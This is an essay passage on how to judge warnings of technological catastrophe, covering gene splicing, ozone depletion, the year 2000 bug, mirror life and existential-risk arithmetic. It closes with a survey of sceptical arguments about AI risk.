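The paradox also gives an excuse to anyone whose predicted disaster did not happen. Ehrlich could not claim that *The Population Bomb* saved India from famine, because India imported Borlaug's wheat two years before the book came out. In other cases it is harder to tell an averted disaster from a false alarm. It helps if someone has tested how the harm was supposed to come about, and it helps more if some places took no action and can be compared with those that did. For dangers to the atmosphere, which everyone shares, no such comparison is possible, and the best substitute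 is a simulation of the world without action.

### Gene splicing

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread the virus's genes. Berg put the experiment off. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer published an easy way to move genes into bacteria, and soon many laboratories could do the kind of experiment Berg had put off.

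In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would give them genes from animal viruses. The scientists admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

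About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume gene-splicing experiments. They agreed that most work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into rules for the researchers it funded.

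Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH then tested the fear by splicing the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli*. Mice that swallowed the bacteria did not catch the virus. Other specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain had become too weak after decades in culture to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it carried. The NIH began to relax its rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

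After the rules were relaxed, thousands of laboratories dropped most of the original safeguards. No outbreak of the kind Pollack feared followed, so the safeguards can't be what had prevented one. The danger from ordinary experiments was probably never large. James Watson later regretted signing the letter.

The warning was still reasonable in 1974, when there was almost no evidence either way. It also delayed most research by months rather than years, and insulin made by spliced bacteria was on sale by 1982. But Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and in the same decade the Soviet Union began a secret programme to develop them with the new methods.

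### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn and skin cancer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans because these gases are not poisonous and react with almost nothing.

Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, credit the discovery of the danger to a 1974 paper in *Nature* by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland. Because nothing in the lower air breaks CFCs down, they drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light knocks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

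Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound.

The amount of ozone the world would lose was harder to estimate. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent. It raised its estimate to about 16 per cent in 1979, then lowered it to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but by the early 1980s the problem seemed less serious.

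In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about a third. No model had predicted this, and the models had left out the role of clouds. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica each winter, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Harmless chlorine compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles and turn into forms that sunlight can split, so ozone disappears quickly when the sun returns in spring. In September 1987 research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO), a compound involved in ozone destruction, where ozone was low.

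Governments signed the Montreal Protocol that same month, before scientists had analysed the results of those flights. The protocol required only that production of the main CFCs be halved by the end of the century. Later amendments turned this into a ban, which took effect in rich countries in 1996.

### The world avoided

Newman and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the use of ozone-destroying chemicals had instead grown by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Skin-burning ultraviolet light in summer more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, enough to cause sunburn in Washington in about five minutes. Richard Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work so well and had been "pretty naive about the politics".

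The simulation implausibly assumes that nobody reacts for decades as sunlight becomes dangerous. But the main CFCs last for 50 to 100 years in the air, so even a quick reaction to obvious damage would have come too late for a couple of generations. Newman and colleagues show that the treaty prevented very serious harm, but they did not calculate harvests or deaths, so they can't show that civilisation would have collapsed.

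If present policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates come from the 2022 international assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

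A single year's hole is poor evidence about this trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, and notes that ozone levels inside the hole were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

The treaty has not stopped all emissions of the gases it bans. Monitoring stations detected a rise in emissions of one of them, CFC-11, that no country had reported. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the effect of these emissions had been very small so far, but that hidden stocks in insulating foam might delay recovery by about two years.

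A legal exemption that lets factories use ozone-destroying chemicals as raw materials for other products may matter more. The negotiators allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the figure at about 3.6 per cent. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the paper's estimate that this could delay recovery in the mid-latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. WMO's date for the world outside the poles is 2040. A seven-year delay doesn't explain that 33-year gap, so the two dates are probably based on different measures of recovery.

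### The year 2000 bug

Early programmers saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits. In 2000, such a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 00 − 65, or minus 65. Some systems failed well before 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000.

Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer consultant, publicised the year 2000 bug in a 1993 article, "Doomsday 2000". Some later forecasts greatly exaggerated the danger. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a severe worldwide recession at 70 per cent. But de Jager announced in early 1999 that enough repairs were under way to avoid doomsday, and he was on a transatlantic flight at midnight on New Year's Eve.

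Estimates of world spending on the year 2000 bug usually range from $300 billion to $600 billion. When 2000 began, power stayed on and aircraft kept flying, but the Pentagon lost part of its spy-satellite data for several days. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got the ages of pregnant women wrong, and nobody noticed until May. As a result, more than 150 women who should have had further tests were told they had a low risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

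Countries such as Italy and Russia spent far less than the United States and Britain on fixing the year 2000 bug, and they also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that most of the money was therefore wasted. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries relied less on computers and, by starting late, could use software that American firms had already fixed. That is a fair answer about Russia, but it is less convincing for the many small American businesses that did nothing until something broke and came to little harm.

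But a bank with millions of accounts cannot correct errors by hand the way a small shop can correct a wrong invoice. The year 2000 repairs to large old systems in banks, pension offices and tax departments were probably necessary, though much of the checking of lifts, pumps and other equipment probably was not. Even without repairs, civilisation was never likely to collapse, because most faults would have produced wrong bills and stopped machines that people could fix within days or weeks.

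### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves. Life on earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. The amino acids in proteins are left-handed and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which interest drug companies because the body is slow to break them down. There are no mirror bacteria, in which all of these molecules would be reversed.

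In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy it. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and the microbes that eat them could not easily attack it either. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) describes the feared result as disease in people, animals and plants.

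Most food on earth has the wrong handedness to feed a mirror bacterium, but some nutrients have no handedness. Although these are fairly scarce, the scientists who gave the warning think that a population with no predators might spread anyway, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Researchers could also engineer the bacteria to eat ordinary food.

Some of the signatories had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. Several said in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they rarely call for a ban on research, and would change their minds if compelling evidence showed the risk was acceptable.

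By 2026 the warning had led to many meetings and several policy studies. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that mirror life might be possible in 10 to 30 years. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States start early on laws and treaties, which take years, and not count on medicines and other defences. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports wide agreement that nobody should build it, but says that preventing it is proving difficult. One reason is that useful research on mirror molecules also produces some of the parts needed to build mirror life, so somebody has to decide where that research should stop.

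The usual evidence for judging a warning isn't available for mirror life. Scientists have tested parts of the argument, such as the resistance of mirror proteins to digestion, but testing all of it would mean building the organism. If nobody ever does, people may well call the warning a panic. It still looks proportionate, because the scientists who gave it believe that nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium, and the medical benefits come from the mirror molecules alone. Even a small chance of such a large loss justifies stopping when there is so little to give up.

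### Grey goo and black holes

Some fears faded without any need for preventive action. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that built copies of themselves from whatever they touched and could turn all life on earth to dust within days. People called this "grey goo", and Bill Joy's 2000 essay made it famous.

Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, calculated in the same year how fast goo could spread. Taking living matter apart and rebuilding it releases heat. Machines that worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C would need around 20 months to finish, and people would notice faster ones sooner. By this calculation, people would have some time to respond, though they might not succeed. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not work at all, because their tools would not have room to handle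 atoms one by one and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that a factory has no use for machines that can feed and copy themselves in the wild, so nobody would make them by accident.

Concern about grey goo therefore faded mainly because nobody could build it or had much reason to. Bacteria already copy themselves using material from their surroundings, and they are held back mostly by lack of food and by natural enemies. Mirror life raises nearly the same fear, with a living organism in place of the machine, and biologists can explain much more exactly how it would escape its enemies.

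Physicists answered the fear of particle colliders more decisively. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened near Geneva in 2008, two men sued in Hawaii to stop it, saying it might create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been hitting the earth with at least as much energy for billions of years. By one official estimate, these rays had already repeated the collider's whole planned programme about 100,000 times.

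That answer had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the earth, while one made by two beams meeting head-on might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano closed the gap in 2008 by looking at white dwarfs, burnt-out stars so dense that they would stop even a fast black hole. If such black holes could form and were dangerous, cosmic rays would have destroyed these stars long ago, yet astronomers see many that are over a billion years old. The argument also avoids survivorship bias, because we would be here to count white dwarfs whether or not black holes destroyed them.

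### What the better warnings had in common

Molina and Rowland described each step by which gases from spray cans could damage the ozone layer, so other chemists could check every one. De Jager's readers could find the faulty lines in their own programs. People could measure early signs of both problems, and specialists gave both warnings, whereas Baldwin was a politician and Ehrlich's own research was on butterflies. Berg and some of the mirror-life scientists also gave up work of their own, which makes it harder to accuse them of seeking attention.

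Gene splicing is an exception, because leading specialists described a definite mechanism and the danger still turned out to be small. Teller also described a definite mechanism when he asked whether a bomb could ignite the air. A clear mechanism makes a warning worth investigating, partly because it lets someone show that the warning is wrong.

Requiring measurable early signs before acting on a warning works poorly for some dangers. There would be no sign of harm from a mirror bacterium before one existed, and the first to escape might be impossible to contain. Even the ozone hole had already formed when Farman's team reported it.

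Specialists can also miss a danger altogether. In 1930 Thomas Midgley, the engineer who had earlier put lead in petrol, inhaled a new CFC before an audience of chemists and blew out a candle with it to show that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. James Lovelock, the first scientist to measure CFCs in the open air, wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard", a year before Molina and Rowland published their paper on the threat to the ozone layer.

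## What a record of false alarms can prove: the calculations made since 2000

Grey goo was only one of the dangers that Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, described in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differed from earlier weapons because an organism or a tiny robot might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that a small group might need only knowledge to misuse these technologies, while a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and a large programme. He wanted people to give up some lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons.

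He thought the breakthrough needed for molecule-sized building machines was "quite likely" within 20 years. That date has passed, and nobody has built one. He also expected that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030. He could only quote other people's guesses about the overall danger. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through".

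In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life that originated on earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A collapse that people recover from doesn't count, however many die in it. Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about such risks. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he called this a subjective opinion and set no date.

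Bostrom also argued, much as Huzar had in 1855, that people cannot learn by trial and error from a disaster that nobody survives. Sceptics reply that there have been many alarms and no such disaster. How much that record should lower the estimated odds is partly a matter of arithmetic.

### Counting the alarms

In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for events that have never happened. If there have been *n* alarms and no disaster, and we know nothing else except that a disaster is possible, the chance that the next alarm is real is

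1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule works as if we had seen one disaster and one false alarm before we began to count. It puts the chance that the next warning will prove right at 4.5 per cent after 20 false alarms and 1.9 per cent after 50. Even a 1.9 per cent chance of losing civilisation justifies spending a great deal to prevent it.

Laplace used the rule to calculate the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow. Five thousand years of sunrises gave odds of about 1.8 million to one, but he added that anyone who understood why the sun rises would be far more confident. Likewise, someone who understands whether and how a technology could cause the predicted harm can judge an alarm more confidently than someone who only counts past false alarms.

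The answer also depends on what we count, which is the reference-class problem. For a period of years instead of a single alarm, the rule puts the chance of getting through the next *m* years at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1). Here are some ways to count, all with no global collapse so far:

| What we count | Number so far | Chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium's list of predicted collapses | 7 | 11% for the next prediction |
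| Those on the list that events have tested | 4 | 17% for the next prediction |
| A longer list of technology alarms | 50 | 1.9% for the next alarm |
| Years since the first nuclear explosion | 81 | 55% over the next century |
| Years of written history, roughly | 5,000 | 2% over the next century |

The second row is shorter because it leaves out fallout, nuclear winter and global warming. There has been no nuclear war since 1945 to test the first two predictions, and global warming is still under way. The row keeps the predictions about bombing, overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution. The predictions about fallout and nuclear winter also aren't independent of each other, since both depend on the same war.

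Few people would believe the 55 per cent. It comes mostly from the rule's starting point, which treats every possible yearly risk, from zero to certainty, as equally likely. That implies a 50 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. Suppose someone starts at 1 per cent instead, and holds that view as firmly as if she had seen one disaster in 100 alarms. Another 20 false alarms would lower her estimate only to 0.83 per cent. With so short a record, the result depends mostly on the starting assumption.

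People have looked for a systematic list of past warnings, both true and false, without finding one. A good list would also record whether the people building the technology shared the fear, and whether the reasoning could have survived expert scrutiny at the time. Lists drawn from famous scares may have another fault. Bostrom suspects that people overrate dangers that make a good story and overlook dull ones.

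Choosing the reference class is therefore a judgement about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) similarly argue that AI forecasts depend more on people's views of how technology develops than on technical facts. One of their examples is Henry Adams, who feared in 1862 that mankind might blow up the world. Forty years later he noticed how regularly coal output doubled, and extended the curve until progress became "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

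### What a quiet decade is worth

Bayes' theorem gives a better way to use the record, because it compares what different people predicted. Suppose a pessimist says that civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in any decade, and an optimist says 0.1 per cent. We have no idea who is right, so we start at even odds. After a decade without a collapse,

new odds on the pessimist = old odds × (0.900 ÷ 0.999)

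The numbers in brackets are the chances each of them gave to a quiet decade. One quiet decade lowers the probability that the pessimist is right from 50 per cent to 47. Seven lower it to about 33 per cent, and it would take roughly 280 quiet years to reach 5 per cent. The probability falls slowly because the pessimist also expected most decades to be quiet.

A quiet decade counts much more heavily against a confident prophet. If we take C. P. Snow's certainty in 1960 about nuclear explosions to mean 99 per cent, and compare him with the same optimist, one quiet decade cuts his chance of being right from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Failed prophecies like his are only weak evidence against anyone who puts the risk at one in ten.

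The same reasoning applies to a person who warns about many things. Someone who gave a 10 per cent chance to each of 20 unrelated disasters should have expected about two of them to happen. Even if her estimates were right, there was a 12 per cent chance that none would happen, so the absence of any disasters would be some evidence against her judgement, but not enough to discredit it.

These calculations leave out some evidence. A decade without disaster is weaker evidence against a warning if people acted on it. A near miss, such as the false alarm of 1983, should also change the estimated odds, by an amount that depends on how many more checks would have had to fail for disaster to follow.

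### A rising average and a rare disaster

Economic growth can make a dangerous period look safe. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year for a century, they end up 7.2 times as high (1.02^100). If civilisation also has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century (0.999^100). If it survives, an economist looking back would see a century of growth and no sign of the risk.

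Even an average that includes the risk of collapse can mislead. If the yearly chance of collapse were 2 per cent, civilisation would have only a 13 per cent chance of lasting the century. But the survivors would be 7.2 times as rich, so even if a collapse left people with nothing, the expected income at the end would still be about 96 per cent of what it was at the start. The average would show only a small loss, although civilisation would probably have collapsed. Anyone who cares about the people in the collapse has to consider the worst outcomes separately.

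### The anthropic shadow

Studying only the people who survived a danger may give a false impression of it. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them ever had a fatal heart attack. Survivorship bias makes this finding worthless, because he would have found the same thing whatever they ate.

The earth's record of past disasters might have the same fault. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) points out that nobody can find evidence of a past disaster that would have prevented human beings from existing. Its example is an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and would leave humanity a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

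Of 1,000 planets like this, 500 would have no eruption. The other 500 would have one, and people would survive on 50 of them. People would therefore be alive to study the rocks on 550 planets, and would find signs of an eruption on only 50 of those, or 9 per cent. The true chance is 50 per cent, so the survivors' records would make it look 5.5 times too small. The deadlier the event, the larger the gap. Ćirković and colleagues had mainly natural hazards in mind, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, whose frequency scientists estimate partly from traces on earth.

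The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that this is a mistake, because survival is itself evidence that the danger is low, and this cancels the bias. To see how, suppose there are also 1,000 calm planets, where the chance of an eruption is only 10 per cent. Of these, 900 have no eruption and another 10 survive one.

A scientist who finds no eruption in her planet's past could be on any of 500 dangerous planets or 900 calm ones, so she should think there is a 36 per cent chance that hers is dangerous. These numbers would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone. If she does find an eruption, the chance that her planet is dangerous is 50 in 60 if eruptions are deadly and the same, 500 in 600, if they are harmless. She can therefore interpret the rocks in the ordinary way, without correcting for the chance that eruptions kill observers.

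Thomas makes the point with a Martian who watches the earth from a safe distance. She would exist whatever happened here, so survivorship bias doesn't affect her, but she has the same geological record as we do and should draw the same conclusion. *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses the example of a planet where the catastrophe kills nobody but may turn the sky permanently green. People living there under a blue sky have a history filtered in the same way as ours, and their evidence is not mysterious.

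*SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* applies this to the Cold War. It starts with even odds between a world where the Cold War had a 99 per cent chance of ending in nuclear extinction and one where the chance was 10 per cent. Given that people survived, the probability that they were in the first world falls to 1.1 per cent. This holds even under the self-sampling assumption, the rule that we should reason as if we were picked at random from everyone who ever lives.

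Thomas admits that his argument depends on contested views about how to treat evidence of one's own existence, but he has a better case than Bostrom. Bostrom went too far in 2002 when he wrote that, if most planets like ours lose their life early, our past success gives "no ground for expecting success in the future". A long safe record is still some evidence, although survivorship bias is a good objection to studying only the societies that lasted.

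The related doomsday argument tries to predict extinction from how many people have lived so far. About 100 billion have been born. If each of us is a random member of the whole human race, past and future, we are unlikely to be among the very first, so there are probably not vast numbers still to come. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses this argument to estimate an extinction risk of about 0.2 per cent a year this century. Bostrom rejects the argument because he thinks its conditions don't hold in our case. *Apocalypse Now?* also says that the astronomer Martin Rees put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 50 per cent, but Rees was writing about the survival of our present civilisation, which is much easier to destroy than the species.

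### Two hundred thousand years against eighty-one

For natural dangers the record of survival is long enough to be useful. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is *μ*, the chance of lasting *t* years is

e^(−*μt*)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, our species would have had less than one chance in a million of surviving this long, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, it would have had one chance in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. The whole genus *Homo* has lasted about ten times as long, so the likely upper limit falls to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century.

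Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered survivorship bias and judged that it made little difference. Thomas says it makes none. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom, argues that events that would sterilise a whole region of space are probably rare. If they were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The earth formed late, some nine billion years after the Big Bang, and from this they calculate that such events probably happen less than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas gets a longer interval, 4.5 billion years, simply from the time that has passed without one.

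None of this applies to dangers our ancestors never faced. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. By the one-in-ten standard that gave the figure of 1 in 87,000, getting through those years without catastrophe rules out only a yearly risk above about 2.8 per cent, or 1 in 35. For a technology invented last year, survival rules out almost no level of risk.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people keep inventing and cannot uninvent a technology.

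His main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Nobody knew this in 1933, when Leo Szilard first thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people, a few would want to destroy a city, and no government could stop all of them. On this account, the world avoided that outcome mainly because of physics rather than careful policy.

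Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals and settling matters between states. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false.

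The urn is a good answer to the argument that past inventions turned out well, since drawing only white and grey balls so far doesn't show that there are no black ones. But it makes danger look like a fixed property of each invention. Whether a new virus could devastate the world depends on vaccines, air filters and hospitals, which are also inventions. Bostrom had allowed for this in 2002, when he proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

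His remedies are also alarming. He describes a state in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones so that the police can prevent a catastrophe, and he accepts that this system could also help a tyrant. Landau-Taylor notes in Palladium that people have called for some form of world government in response to every technology they thought would end civilisation, from bombers onwards. That pattern doesn't refute Bostrom, but it is a reason to ask for strong evidence before accepting a permanent police state, which would do enormous harm for nothing if the alarm were false.

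### Ord's estimates and Thorstad's objections

Toby Ord, who worked on the natural extinction estimate, gave his own figures for the next hundred years in *The Precipice*:

| Cause | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next century |
|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| AI that does not share human aims | 1 in 10 |
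| All causes together | 1 in 6 |

The figure for natural causes is based on humanity's long record of survival. The others are Ord's judgement, and he warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. They also cover only permanent disasters. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and took two centuries to recover from would be a collapse by most definitions, but would not count towards his 1 in 1,000 estimate.

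The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised these numbers in his essay series *Exaggerating the Risks*. He thinks that Ord and others offer far too little evidence for figures as high as 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and that specialists in the relevant sciences are often more sceptical. This is a fair complaint. Ord can explain how people might make a pandemic worse than any in nature, but his choice of 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000 is largely intuition.

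Thorstad makes a more surprising argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Many people who worry about extinction say that preventing it matters enormously because the future could be so long. He shows that a high risk undermines this. If every century carries a risk *r*, humanity can expect to get through

(1 − *r*) ÷ *r* centuries

If the risk is Ord's 1 in 6 in every century, the expected number of centuries humanity survives is five. Removing this century's risk completely raises it to six, a gain of one, because the danger returns in the next century. If the risk is 1 in 1,000, the expected number rises from 999 to 1,000, which is also a gain of one. So a higher risk does not make safety work more valuable.

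Ord answers that the present danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 1,000 in every later one. Humanity can then expect to last about 833 centuries, and removing this century's risk adds about 167. Thorstad replies that nobody has given good reasons to expect the risk to fall so sharply. Even if he is right, preventing a catastrophe could be well worth the cost, because one extra century is worth a great deal to the people who would live in it.

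### The forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether experts and good forecasters could settle such disagreements by arguing. The participants were 80 experts on the various dangers and existential risk in general, and 89 "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier contests to predict political and economic events.

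They first made forecasts alone, then in teams of their own kind, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading other teams' arguments. The organisers paid prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Since nobody could wait until 2100 to collect, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the other group would say. A "catastrophe" meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

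| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| All causes | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Both groups barely changed their views after months of argument. But even the less worried group estimated a 9 per cent chance of a disaster that would kill about 800 million people, three times the share of humanity that died in the Second World War.

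By 2025 some of the short-term questions had answers. One was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by the end of that year. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the experts at 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the eventual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

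Both groups therefore badly underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. This weakens any argument for low risk that assumes AI will progress slowly, though skill at mathematics does not by itself make AI catastrophic. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate individuals were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the rest.

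The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which devotes much of its attention to these risks, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People are also bad at expressing very small chances. When the institute asked American college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent. When it asked others for odds and gave them examples of rare events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million.

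Superforecasters earned their name on questions that had answers within months, but nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way. Humanity's survival to 2100 would not settle whether the experts' 6 per cent or the superforecasters' 1 per cent was the right estimate. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should still give the experts' estimate a 49 per cent chance.

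## How history is used for and against warnings about AI, 2023 to 2026

Most people in the public argument about AI compare it with something in the past, and few do this kind of arithmetic. The historian Ada Palmer says in *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) that people make such comparisons whenever the world seems to be in crisis. During the French Revolution, for example, people dressed in what they imagined the ancient Romans had worn.

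Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks historical comparisons usually reassure people. Writers who liken AI to the nuclear arms race choose a case in which governments managed the danger. Survivorship bias makes such reassuring examples hard to avoid.

### What the sceptics take from history

In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) accepts that AI may upend how people live, work and think, but points out that technology has made lives better. As with earlier machines, that record is a better reason to expect AI to make people richer than to think it is safe.

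The political scientist John Mueller, who thinks people have exaggerated the nuclear danger, treats AI as the latest in a long list of alarms. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller, 2026), he recalls that the American diplomat Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world". When the Cold War ended without one, people worried about Japan, then China, then terrorism.

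Nearly all of Mueller's examples are forecasts of war. They show that people are bad at predicting what governments will do, but they are little evidence about whether engineers can control a new kind of machine. He also quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial that argued society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If so, somebody first has to warn society that the innovation is dangerous and persuade it to act.

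His complaint about wording is harder to answer. If everyone is still alive in 2036, people who now give AI a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade can claim they were 90 per cent right. That claim would be fair, but it would say little for their forecasting, because a 10 per cent forecast is consistent with almost any outcome. Readers have to judge these forecasters on predictions that can be checked sooner.

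Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws need only modest changes, because there is no "one" AI, only tools with separate uses in fields such as medicine, communications and defence. He cites in support both Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden. Khan only partly supports his case, since she also wrote that governments "can and must" pursue new efforts alongside the old laws. Ordinary law works well for a faulty medical program, because a court can award damages and the maker can fix the fault, but it works badly for a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. A single AI model can also now draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions, so a fault in it could affect all these uses at once.

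The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest sceptical case in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable with electricity or the internet, both of which changed a great deal. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use those products, and argue that the last step determines how fast change happens. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but most of the gain in output came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around many small motors instead of one big steam engine. If AI spreads like that, governments will have decades to adapt.

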